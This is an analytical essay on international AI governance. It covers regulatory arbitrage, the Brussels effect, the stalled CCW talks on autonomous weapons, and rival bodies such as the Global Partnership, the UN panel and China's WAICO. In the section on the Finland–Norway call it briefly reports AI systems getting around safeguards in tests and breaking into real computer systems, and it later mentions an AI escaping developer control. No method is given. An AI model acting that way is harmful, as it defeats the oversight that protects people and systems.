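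Location can also matter within a single market if different authorities enforce the same law. In a regulatory sandbox, for example, a company can develop and test an AI system under a national authority's supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that companies will exploit differences between the national schemes and that some sandboxes will attract far more interest than others. Such regulatory arbitrage might be harmless if companies prefer the authorities with the most expertise, but less so if they prefer those that scrutinise them least.

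A more serious limit of market-access rules is that they protect customers better than bystanders. If a firm withholds a powerful model from the strict market, or never intended to sell it there, criminals in another country may still be able to use it to attack computers in that market. Preventing this kind of harm requires regulating the model where the firm develops it or where people use it, and a firm may be able to avoid such rules by moving. Relocation therefore seems most worrying for dangers that easily cross borders, and Smuha expected governments to have the least reason to act in those cases.

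### The Brussels effect

Market access can also make rules spread. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called the spread of EU rules in this way the Brussels effect. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied the theory to the draft AI Act and distinguished a *de facto* effect, in which companies also sell EU-compliant products in other countries, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments adopt similar laws.

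The *de facto* effect depends on whether one version of a product is cheaper than two. In the earlier example, suppose that a separate version for the strict market costs 2 a year to maintain, and that selling the compliant version everywhere would lose the firm 1 because customers elsewhere find it slightly less attractive. After the compliance cost of 3, the firm keeps 96 with one version and 95 with two, so it sells the compliant version everywhere. If the loss elsewhere were 4, the firm would keep 93 with one version, so it would maintain two.

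Siegmann and Anderljung name five factors that make a *de facto* effect more likely:

- The market is large, and multinational firms serve it.
- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere in at least some respects, since otherwise firms would have nothing to change.
- Its regulators are capable enough to write good rules and enforce them.
- Demand is inelastic, meaning that customers will keep buying if compliance makes the product somewhat more expensive or less useful.
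- Separate versions are expensive, for instance because developers would have to make a fundamental change early on and then maintain two sets of software.

They thought the EU did well on the first three, but that the other two varied a lot between products. They expected a *de facto* effect for medical devices and some systems for managing workers, and were more doubtful about credit scoring, where markets are more regional. The draft's main requirements covered only "high-risk" products, an estimated 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market.

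Smuha describes one way the *de jure* effect might arise. Country A adopts strict requirements, which companies from country B must meet if they sell in country A. Those companies now have a cost that their purely domestic competitors don't, so they lobby their own government to impose the same requirements on everyone. Country B ends up with country A's rules, and its companies have to catch up with those of country A, which have already adapted. This assumes that country A has a large market open to foreign trade. It also assumes, perhaps optimistically, that the exporters would rather burden their competitors than ask country A to relax its rules. Siegmann and Anderljung mention other possible routes, including trade agreements and foreign governments simply thinking that the EU's rules are good.

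Both forms of the Brussels effect work in the opposite direction to a race to the bottom, but the same firm can contribute to both trends. It might sell a compliant product worldwide because of a market-access rule, while moving its training to a country with more permissive copyright law.

### What common rules would cost

If every country had the same rules and enforced them equally, a firm would have no legal reason to move. Smuha saw this as one advantage of convergence, along with basic protection for people wherever they live. But she thought countries with different values might agree only on safeguards that the least protective of them would accept, so she wanted each country to remain free to adopt stronger ones within its own territory. She also thought an agreement might not last, particularly if it was vague or had no penalties.

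She also gave two reasons why even a strict and stable agreement might be premature. Like the defenders of polycentric governance, she valued experiments. If governments harmonised their rules and made a mistake, they would make it everywhere, with no competing model to learn from. AI would also affect countries differently. Some poorer countries, for instance, depend more on jobs that are easy to automate, and rules designed for rich countries might not suit them.

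Smuha therefore favoured a mixture of cooperation and competition, which she called "co-opetition", a term from earlier work on regulation. Governments would harmonise their rules where unregulated AI in one country was likely to harm people in another, and could safely compete in other areas. This seems sensible, but the areas that most need common rules may be the hardest to agree on. Her examples of harm to people abroad included cyberattacks and warfare, and she acknowledged that states easily break even binding agreements when they consider their sovereignty at stake, as in military matters.

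### Trading arbitrage against fragmentation

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, describe a trade-off between the risk of regulatory arbitrage and the risk of regulatory fragmentation, which everyone faces as governments compete with each other over AI and companies try to influence the rules. They use "fragmentation" to mean divergence between national rules, whereas Cihon and colleagues worried about a patchwork of international bodies.

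A government that wants to stop arbitrage has to extend its control, which it can do by applying its law to conduct abroad, restricting which foreign systems people may use, or requiring local control of data. Each measure makes it harder for a firm to benefit from lenient rules elsewhere. But if many governments do this and their rules differ, firms must build separate products for each country or abandon some markets. A government that tolerates some arbitrage avoids some of these problems but gives its citizens less protection.

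In their summary of the article for *ProMarket*, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the choices within one country as a game. The government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies decide whether to comply or evade. If they evade, the government can tolerate it or enforce the rules more strictly, including against conduct abroad. Finally, companies may leave the market. The possible outcomes are no regulation, compliance, partial evasion or withdrawal. Firms are more likely to comply if evasion would cost them more or if they fear tougher rules later.

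With many countries in the game, they see four possible outcomes:

- Countries keep different rules and accept some arbitrage, while companies continue to operate across borders.
- Governments harmonise their rules, as competition authorities partly did for mergers because one country's veto could be so costly to the companies involved.
- One powerful jurisdiction sets the standard for everyone, as the EU did when Apple switched to USB-C chargers worldwide.
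- Countries insist on controlling AI within their own borders, whatever the cost, and the world market splits up.

They expect something close to the last of these, with selective cooperation among groups of allied countries. They think both worldwide harmonisation and a Brussels effect are unlikely in the short to medium term, because AI has become too closely tied to geopolitical competition and industrial policy. Siegmann and Anderljung had been more hopeful about the Brussels effect three years earlier. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because they predicted the effect only for parts of the EU's regulation, and a company might still sell one compliant medical device worldwide even if most AI rules differ from country to country.

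Lancieri and colleagues think President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several of the previous administration's safety and transparency requirements, may encourage companies to shift operations to the United States. This is plausible, but they do not name a company that did so, and many of the leading developers were already there. Their clearest examples of companies responding to strict rules are withdrawals and delays, such as Google's departure from China over censorship, and Meta's and Apple's decisions to delay or avoid releasing some AI products in Europe. These examples are evidence that rules can reduce a country's access to products, but not that firms escape rules by moving.

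The paper has a better case that location can affect enforcement. It claims that technology companies captured the Irish privacy regulator and so prevented it from enforcing the GDPR, but the summary does not give evidence for this serious accusation. Ireland still matters because many large American technology companies have their European headquarters there, and under the GDPR the authority in the country of a company's main European base usually leads on cross-border cases. A company that chooses its base in Europe therefore also chooses its main privacy regulator, even though the law is the same throughout the EU.

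Lancieri and colleagues are most worried that governments will harmonise their rules on terms that companies have pushed for and that badly harm everyone else. Such an international agreement would end regulatory arbitrage because the rules would be lenient everywhere.

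## Autonomous weapons talks in Geneva and New York

In 2020, the clearest live case of forum shopping over AI was a threat by campaigners, not yet carried out, to leave the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Governments had spent years in these talks without agreeing on any binding rules. *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Cihon and colleagues thought that the campaigners' departure could either speed up progress or produce weak agreements.

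Since then the UN General Assembly in New York has taken up autonomous weapons, governments have held separate summits on military AI, and the Geneva talks have produced a decision. The extra venues may have put pressure on the Geneva talks, or they may have helped opponents of a treaty get the weakest text.

### A convention in which anyone can say no

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with 128 parties. Its rules on particular weapons are in five protocols. Governments adopted the newest, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, calls this a de facto veto and says it tends to produce lowest-common-denominator results or none.

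Governments began to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014. In November 2023 they gave their expert group the more definite task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). The group could draft parts of an agreement, but governments had not agreed that there would be one or that it would be binding. The group also received three years for the work, its longest mandate so far, as its Dutch chair noted in a speech (Government of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*).

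The group met formally for 30 days and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The report describes what makes these weapons distinctive and recognises that using them lawfully requires human judgment and control. An automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, shows that most speakers were pleased to have any report. But Brazil complained that the report no longer mentioned reliability, predictability or traceability, which had been in every earlier version, and Austria said that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Belgium had already warned in March against a "consensus spree" of deletions, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

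### The landmine precedent

In 1996 the parties to the CCW tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada then invited governments that wanted a ban to negotiate one outside the convention, and they signed the Ottawa Treaty in December 1997. Norway led a similar process on cluster munitions, which produced a treaty in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

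These treaties succeeded because their supporters went ahead without the countries that objected. This also limits what supporters can achieve inside the CCW by threatening to leave, because a state that would never join the new treaty loses little when the others go, unless the treaty stigmatises the weapon. India seems to take that possibility seriously, since it asked at the September meeting that any future framework avoid stigmatising emerging technologies.

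The landmine treaty has also become a less encouraging example. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave it, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined. Of the five, only Finland is among the 44 states that called for negotiations on autonomous weapons in a working paper published by the United Nations (2025). Landmines were old and cheap, and many armies could do without them. Governments may find it harder to renounce a weapon they are still learning to build and expect their enemies to use.

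### New York and the military AI summits

The General Assembly includes every UN member and decides by majority vote, so no country has a veto, but its resolutions on weapons do not bind governments. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, first voted on autonomous weapons on 1 November 2023, when it asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A resolution in 2024 led to consultations in New York the next year, where the chair of the Geneva group explained the group's work. Stop Killer Robots (2025), the main campaign coalition, reported that in 2025 the committee asked the CCW's parties to work towards completing their elements "with a view to future negotiation". On 29 October 2026 the committee called on them to move on to negotiations.

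Support for the resolution barely changed even though its requests became stronger each time, with 164 votes in favour in 2023, 161 in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in 2026. The United States voted in favour in 2023 but was one of five countries to vote against in 2026, with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. Nine countries abstained that year.

None of these resolutions started treaty negotiations in New York, and the last two sent the subject back to Geneva. The two venues were also in regular contact. The Geneva chair briefed governments alongside the First Committee and invited those outside the convention to join his group's work, according to the UN disarmament office's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. The Assembly was therefore less of a rival to Geneva than the Ottawa process had been.

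The summits covered military AI in general. The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023, and others followed in Seoul in 2024 and Spain in 2026. They produced statements without legal force. At The Hague the United States also launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than fifty states later endorsed, though not Russia or China. The declaration includes promises to review weapons for legality, test systems, and keep the ability to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. In Spain only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the final text, and the United States and China did not.

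### The decision of November 2026

On 23 October 2026 the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed that the CCW's parties negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to go faster, with 25 days and a draft in 2027, as Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) reports, relying on the Guardian.

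The conference opened on 16 November and ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. The most detailed account is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He plainly wants a treaty, but he gives the wording at each stage:

- Early in the week, a clear majority supported a binding protocol by 2028.
- By Thursday evening, delegations had proposed "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol".
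- On Friday afternoon, a new draft referred to a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. Later drafts changed this to a protocol, and then to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
- At around 2 a.m., the text still had governments negotiating an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3.30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

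The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and gave the experts two years to do it. They left open whether it would be legally binding.

Bot Mutiny called the result a collapse, while Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stressed how little had been agreed. The Science Diplomat's November 2026 report was titled *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. These descriptions are compatible because the new mandate is a small step forward, from formulating elements of an instrument to writing the instrument, but no government has promised anything about what it will contain.

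Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. His evidence is stronger against Russia, which reportedly objected on the last night to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The American position was softer in form. According to The Science Diplomat, the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. China's part is harder to judge, because in September it supported developing rules within the convention but asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

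### Whether New York put pressure on Geneva

Some of the record fits this. The CCW's parties agreed on a more ambitious mandate in November 2023, about two weeks after the First Committee's first vote on autonomous weapons. The number of states that support negotiating in Geneva from the group's draft grew from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, a project linked to the campaign.

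Governments also knew that the talks might move to another forum. At the September meeting, Russia called discussion in other forums counterproductive, South Korea warned that fragmentation would make the effort less coherent, and India opposed parallel mandates or sets of rules. Belgium came close to a threat when it told the First Committee in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate "would significantly weaken stakeholders' confidence" in the CCW.

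The timing is weak evidence, however. The First Committee votes in late October or early November, and the CCW usually holds its main meeting in mid-November, so almost any step in Geneva will come shortly after a vote in New York, whether or not the vote had any effect. The Geneva talks may also have influenced the votes in New York. Governments went to New York partly because the Geneva talks were so slow, and the 2025 resolution asked the Geneva group to finish a text it was already writing.

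A third possibility is that the same events influenced the talks in both venues. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots points to the use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine and to growing public alarm. The Geneva draft had also become more complete, which gave hesitant governments something definite to support.

Better evidence would be a government resisting a step in Geneva and then accepting it to keep the subject out of New York. The September warnings do not show this, because the governments that gave them were arguing for staying in Geneva and offered no concessions in return. Russia, whose consent the others needed, told the same meeting that its position on new rules was unchanged. If New York had an effect, it was probably on governments already open to negotiating.

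### Whether opponents used the other venues to get a weaker text

The United States had a weaker alternative to a treaty in its own political declaration, and Løvold reports that it and Russia preferred voluntary guidelines to a protocol. If the United States had offered the declaration as a reason not to negotiate a treaty, that would be good evidence of forum shopping.

But in September the American delegation did not mention the declaration. It asked governments to prioritise discussions in the CCW, where it wanted a multi-year mandate, more meetings, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply existing law. Russia could hardly present the American declaration as a substitute, since it had not endorsed it. And by February 2026 the United States would not sign even the non-binding text of the summit in Spain. The summits' organisers do not seem to oppose rules in Geneva either, since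 one of them, the Netherlands, also chaired the expert group there.

Opponents preferred Geneva. Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that states should choose their own methods of human control, and that the expert group should remain a forum for discussion. A government with these views has an obvious reason to prefer a body in which it has a veto and no need for another venue.

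A government can prefer Geneva without wanting weak rules. South Africa supported a clear negotiating mandate, yet it gave one of the strongest warnings against moving the talks, arguing that agreement needs states with different security interests in the same room. Brazil called the CCW the best path to meaningful rules but added that these could not wait indefinitely. Russia's conduct on the last night is better evidence of its motives than its praise for the convention.

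Having two venues may still have caused harmful delay. As long as Geneva seemed to be making progress, the majority in New York kept referring the subject back there instead of opening its own negotiation. This was partly the majority's choice, and nobody knows whether it would have acted sooner if the CCW had not existed. But the consensus rule is enough to explain the weak text. Russia would have had the same veto in Geneva without the General Assembly, and a single world body with the same rule could have reached the same result.

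### Ways around the veto

Governments could leave the CCW as they did over landmines, or they could use a little-known procedure within it. Stop Killer Robots explains that under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General, who asks the other parties for their views. If a majority agrees (at least 65 of the 128), a negotiating conference follows, and states outside the convention can attend. Panama suggested exploring this option in September.

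By August, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva draft, one more than the procedure requires to convene a conference. But some of the 66 might be willing to negotiate with Russia and the United States and still not be willing to convene a conference over their objections. They would also have to agree on whether the conference could adopt a text by vote, since without voting the veto would return.

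In August, Stop Killer Robots said that the choice of forum mattered less than starting. Singapore gave the main argument for caution in September, saying that a binding treaty could hardly be effective if the states most able to develop and use autonomous weapons stayed out. After the November decision, Løvold wrote that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to pursue rules elsewhere.

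Cihon and colleagues mention a compromise proposed by other scholars: splitting the subject into separate treaties on testing standards, liability and limits on use, so that powerful states could join at least some of them. Testing might be the easiest place to begin. In September the United States said it wanted more work on the review of modified weapons, although it did not say it would accept binding rules on the topic.

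## From a proposed expert panel to rival world organisations

Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons could stay in Geneva and rely on their veto. In 2018 governments had no obvious forum for AI in general, so those that wanted to cooperate had to create one or persuade an existing organisation to take on the subject. By late 2026 they had a panel of scientists at the UN, a partnership inside the OECD, a Chinese-led organisation in Shanghai and several American-led coalitions, and Finland and Norway were gathering support for one more.

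### The panel that became a partnership

In December 2018 Canada and France proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. They modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists review climate research for governments but do not tell them what to do. Such a panel might have given governments a shared account of the evidence on AI, but it would have had no power to make or enforce rules.

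France chaired the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, in 2019 and hoped to launch the panel at that year's summit in Biarritz. Only the United States objected. Its officials thought the plan was too bureaucratic, worried that a focus on regulation would hold back American innovation, and pointed out that the OECD was already working on AI. They dropped the objection in May 2020, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, presented the project as a way for democracies to counter China's use of AI. In June, 14 countries and the EU founded the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence.

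The partnership was a more limited source of scientific advice than the proposed panel. Its experts worked on separate projects, on subjects such as data governance and the future of work, and did not regularly assess the whole field. The OECD provided the secretariat and kept responsibility for policy recommendations.

This looks like dilution, and some of the evidence supports that reading. The United States said openly that it feared regulation, and the other six governments had a strong reason to accommodate the country with most of the leading developers. But Canada and France were already calling the project a partnership in 2019, while the United States was still refusing to join, so American pressure may not explain every change. It is also hard to call the panel a stricter venue when nobody had proposed giving it any rules.

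The clearest loss was time. Governments did not jointly commission a scientific assessment of advanced AI until the British summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the UN did not appoint a panel until 2026, seven years after the original proposal. The American objection accounts for less than a year of this delay. The rest seems to be due to how the founders, including Canada and France, designed the partnership.

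### The merger with the OECD

In July 2024 the partnership's members agreed in New Delhi to merge it with the OECD's work on AI. Twenty-two of the partnership's 28 member countries already belonged to the OECD. The merged body kept the partnership's name and had 44 member countries: all 38 in the OECD, plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore, which were to take part on equal terms.

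This merger consolidated two bodies with much the same members, subject and secretariat, and no government escaped a stricter venue as a result. It is a small example of what Cihon and colleagues hoped for when they asked whether separate AI bodies might organise themselves. The work also ended up where American officials had said in 2019 that it belonged, though by 2024 most members had their own reasons to want less duplication.

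The merger did not help countries outside both organisations. According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, the partnership's founders had defined it around human rights and its members' shared democratic values, which in practice left little room for China and many other countries.

### A second attempt at the United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies open to all member states. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the research each year without recommending policies. Governments, companies and others exchange views in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Neither body deals with military uses or can make binding rules.

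The United States opposed even the expert panel. Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The General Assembly approved the panel's 40 experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against.

A government gains little leniency by voting against a panel that cannot bind it. In 2020, under the same president, Kratsios had brought the United States into the Global Partnership, another group of experts without regulatory powers. The most obvious difference between the two cases was the membership. The partnership consisted of like-minded countries, of which the United States was by far the strongest, while in the General Assembly it has one vote of 193 and China has many supporters. This suggests that the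 United States cared about influence at least as much as about rules. However, much else had changed in six years, including how seriously Washington took the competition with China, so the comparison is not conclusive.

Meanwhile, the United States was building its own groups. In December 2025, it and six allies launched Pax Silica, a coalition focused on AI supply chains, and 25 governments had signed its declaration by August 2026. A separate AI Opportunity Statement attracted 35 signatories in June 2026, as ChinaTechNews.com reports in *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

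### China founds a world organisation

China also wanted its own body, but with open membership. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, in Shanghai in July 2025. For a year, no country formally announced that it would join, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). Then 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026.

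Others followed within weeks, and by November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, as Cao and Sun (2026) report in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. China was the first to ratify the agreement, through its legislature on 6 November, according to *Roundup* (2026) by Xinhua, the state news agency. The ministry's spokesman was still talking about bringing the organisation into operation, so WAICO has a treaty, a host city and members, but no record to judge.

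The fullest description in English comes from SESEC, an office in China that follows Chinese standardisation for European standards bodies. In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), SESEC explains that a Council will take decisions and a Secretariat will carry them out. Any state can join. The organisation has three priorities:

- helping developing countries build up their AI skills and technology, through training, joint research and policy exchanges;
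- matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encouraging shared open-source projects;
- supporting the UN's role in AI governance.

The founding agreement mentions safety and risk, but none of these priorities involves limits on what a developer may build or sell.

SESEC's list from early August has 37 members, of which 16 are in Asia (where it counts Russia), 13 in Africa, 5 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 3 in Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia, Kenya, South Africa, Iran and Vietnam. None of the 37 belongs to the OECD. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, all partners of China in BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, are not on the list, so open membership has evidently not been enough to attract every country outside the Western groups.

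### Where WAICO fits among fifteen instruments

A month before the founding, William Guey and four colleagues, in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to work out where the new body would fit. They used public documents to code 15 selected international instruments and institutions by who may join, how formal the arrangement is, and which values it emphasises.

Formality runs from 0 to 5. An arrangement earns one point for having a budget, and one each for a secretariat, a published charter, rules on how members vote and a clear definition of who the members are. Breadth of membership runs from 0 for a small club to 1 for a body open to all states. For values, the researchers scored the emphasis on each principle as 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of the scores:

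orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The result can lie anywhere between −2 and +3. The EU's AI Act scores −2, which is possible only with full marks for rights and safety and nothing for the other three. These are some of the main results:

| Instrument or body | Who may join | Orientation | Breadth | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as planned | any state | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
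| BRICS statement on AI | a club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| China's 2023 AI governance initiative | any state | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation | any state | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN panel and Dialogue | any state | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Global Partnership | states with shared values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Council of Europe convention | states with shared values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | one region | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

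Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would fill a position no existing organisation holds. The Western bodies are selective and concentrate on rights and safety. The UN bodies are open to all but combine development with human rights, and the regional strategies of poorer countries put development first but have limited membership. Only China's own 2023 initiative, a declaration rather than an organisation, combines open membership with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development.

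The general picture is convincing, but whether the position is empty depends on where one draws the line between groups. UNESCO's recommendation is open to every state and scores +1.0, half a point below China's 2023 initiative and a full point above the UN panel. The researchers nevertheless group UNESCO with the UN, near the centre. A different judgement about a single principle would change a score by half a point, the smallest difference their coding allows. They do not report testing whether a second group of coders would reach the same scores.

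Safety and development also offset each other in the formula. If a development body adopted strict safety rules, its score would move towards the EU's even if it did no less for poorer countries. A score of 0 could mean that a body emphasises everything or nothing.

The choice of cases also limits the findings. Guey and colleagues picked 15 prominent examples from more than a hundred, and they compared WAICO's early plans with negotiated legal texts, which tend to be narrower. They acknowledge both problems. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so it would be useful for somebody else to repeat the coding, though the affiliation is no reason to dismiss it.

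They predicted that mostly developing countries would join, that membership would carry no political condition, and that there would be little overlap with the Global Partnership. All three predictions seem to have been right. Of the 37 countries on SESEC's list, only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belonged to the partnership when it merged with the OECD. The first prediction was fairly safe, since China had aimed the proposal at developing countries from the beginning. The formality score is already out of date because WAICO now has a founding agreement, a Secretariat and a defined membership, which would earn it at least 3 points.

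### Competitive regime creation

Guey and colleagues describe WAICO partly as competitive regime creation, a term from the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane. Their *Contested Multilateralism* (2014) distinguishes two ways for dissatisfied governments to challenge an international institution. One is regime shifting, which developing countries used over patents after TRIPS. The other is competitive regime creation, in which governments set up a new body to compete with the old one. For example, Germany, Denmark and Spain led the creation of the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009 because they thought the International Energy Agency was neglecting renewable energy.

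China had some reason to be dissatisfied. It could not easily join the Global Partnership, and the OECD had written the most widely used AI principles without it. But China was doing well at the UN. It supported the UN panel, and Chinese officials regularly present the UN as the main place for making global rules. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended WAICO's founding and called it a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. He would have been less likely to do that if he regarded WAICO as a competitor to the UN.

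The study favours a milder reading than competition, in which WAICO may work as a caucus where developing countries agree on a position before taking it to larger forums. That would resemble the Group of 77 at UNCTAD more than the American move from WIPO to the trade talks. But the Group of 77 did not have a permanent headquarters in the country of its most powerful supporter, and SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to its members adopting Chinese standards.

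### Pressure to choose sides

In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft letter from the US State Department to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The draft warned them against "duplicative initiatives" and said "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". It did not mention China or WAICO. But *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the Reuters report as saying that the plan was to exclude countries from the American coalition if they also joined China's. The State Department had not sent the letter by mid-August.

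Cihon and colleagues worried in 2020 that international bodies would compete for a few powerful members by offering them easy terms. Here, powerful states are instead competing for members, mostly by offering technology and training. China has promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places, according to ChinaTechNews.com. A small country can benefit as long as it can accept both offers.

A demand for exclusive membership could affect future rules as well. Suppose a small state would gain 6 points from joining a strict safety body, minus 1 for each point of strictness, and 3 points from belonging to a development body with no rules. If it can belong to both, it keeps the 3 points either way and will accept a strictness of up to 6 in the safety body. If it has to choose, it will accept only up to 3, because anything stricter would leave it better off in the development body. In this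 invented example, the lenient body weakens the strict one only when countries have to choose between them. The American coalition is not a strict safety body, so the letter would not have this effect by itself, but it would set an awkward precedent for anyone trying to found such a body.

### The call from Finland and Norway

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. The signatories referred to recent cases in which AI systems had got around safeguards during tests and broken into real computer systems. They addressed three groups:

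- They asked companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release, and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and to make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- They asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

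Verification would make such an institution stricter than anything else governments have tried to build for AI in general. Neither the Global Partnership nor the UN panel was meant to check whether a developer or a government was telling the truth. But the leaders only asked others to explore the idea, and they did not say who would be verified or what would happen to anyone who refused. The request to companies for mandatory testing is also odd, because someone else would have to impose the requirement.

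Leaders from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, signed at the launch, as did the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at the launch. Without the United States and China, where most frontier developers work, the institution would face the same difficulty as a weapons treaty without the main military powers, though it might still bind some important customers and hosts of data centres.

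Three of the original signatories, Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, also belong to WAICO. President Tokayev of Kazakhstan had attended its founding two months earlier and said it could become a leading institution in global AI. He evidently saw no contradiction in also asking for a safety institution. This is some evidence that countries do not join WAICO to escape safety rules, although signing a call commits them to very little.

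Others have suggested different venues for similar work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI and that several European campaign groups want the EU to support it. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in November that the EU was pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Trying three forums at once is forum shopping as Braithwaite and Drahos define it, and in this case the EU is seeking stricter rules.

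### Talks between the United States and China

The most important venue may also be the smallest, the direct talks between the United States and China. The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

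The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

Bilateral talks appeal to both governments because nobody else can vote, propose amendments or see the drafts. Each was already free to ignore the UN panel and stay out of the Finnish and Norwegian initiative, so their choice of forum doesn't show that they wanted to avoid stricter rules. The two states might also agree on something useful that a larger group could not, such as how to warn each other when an AI system escapes its developer's control, but other countries would depend on what the two were willing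 to tell them.

### Whether governments wanted leniency

For most of this period, no one had a stricter venue to avoid. The original panel, the Global Partnership, the UN bodies and WAICO could not bind anyone, and no government proposed giving them that power. The American objection of 2019 is the most plausible case of a government seeking leniency, because officials cited fear of regulation as one reason. Even then, the United States was trying to stop a new forum and had no more lenient one in mind, unless the OECD counts.

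The desire for influence explains more of what countries have done. The United States joined an expert group in a club it could lead and opposed a similar group at the UN. China founded an organisation based in Shanghai, with an agenda it had been promoting since 2023. Smaller countries have joined several bodies at once. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) describes this as a deliberate strategy that Western policymakers mistake for indecision. Its example is the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which cooperates on AI with the United States, China and India without endorsing any one of their approaches. Turbov argues that the association has gained more influence by hosting the discussions than its technology alone would give it.

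States may want both influence and leniency from WAICO, and the two motives are hard to separate. The organisation's founding respect for sovereignty gives members a principled reason to reject outside criticism of how they use AI on their own citizens. Several members have poor human rights records and may value that. The leniency would concern rights more than the safety of frontier models, which very few members could build.

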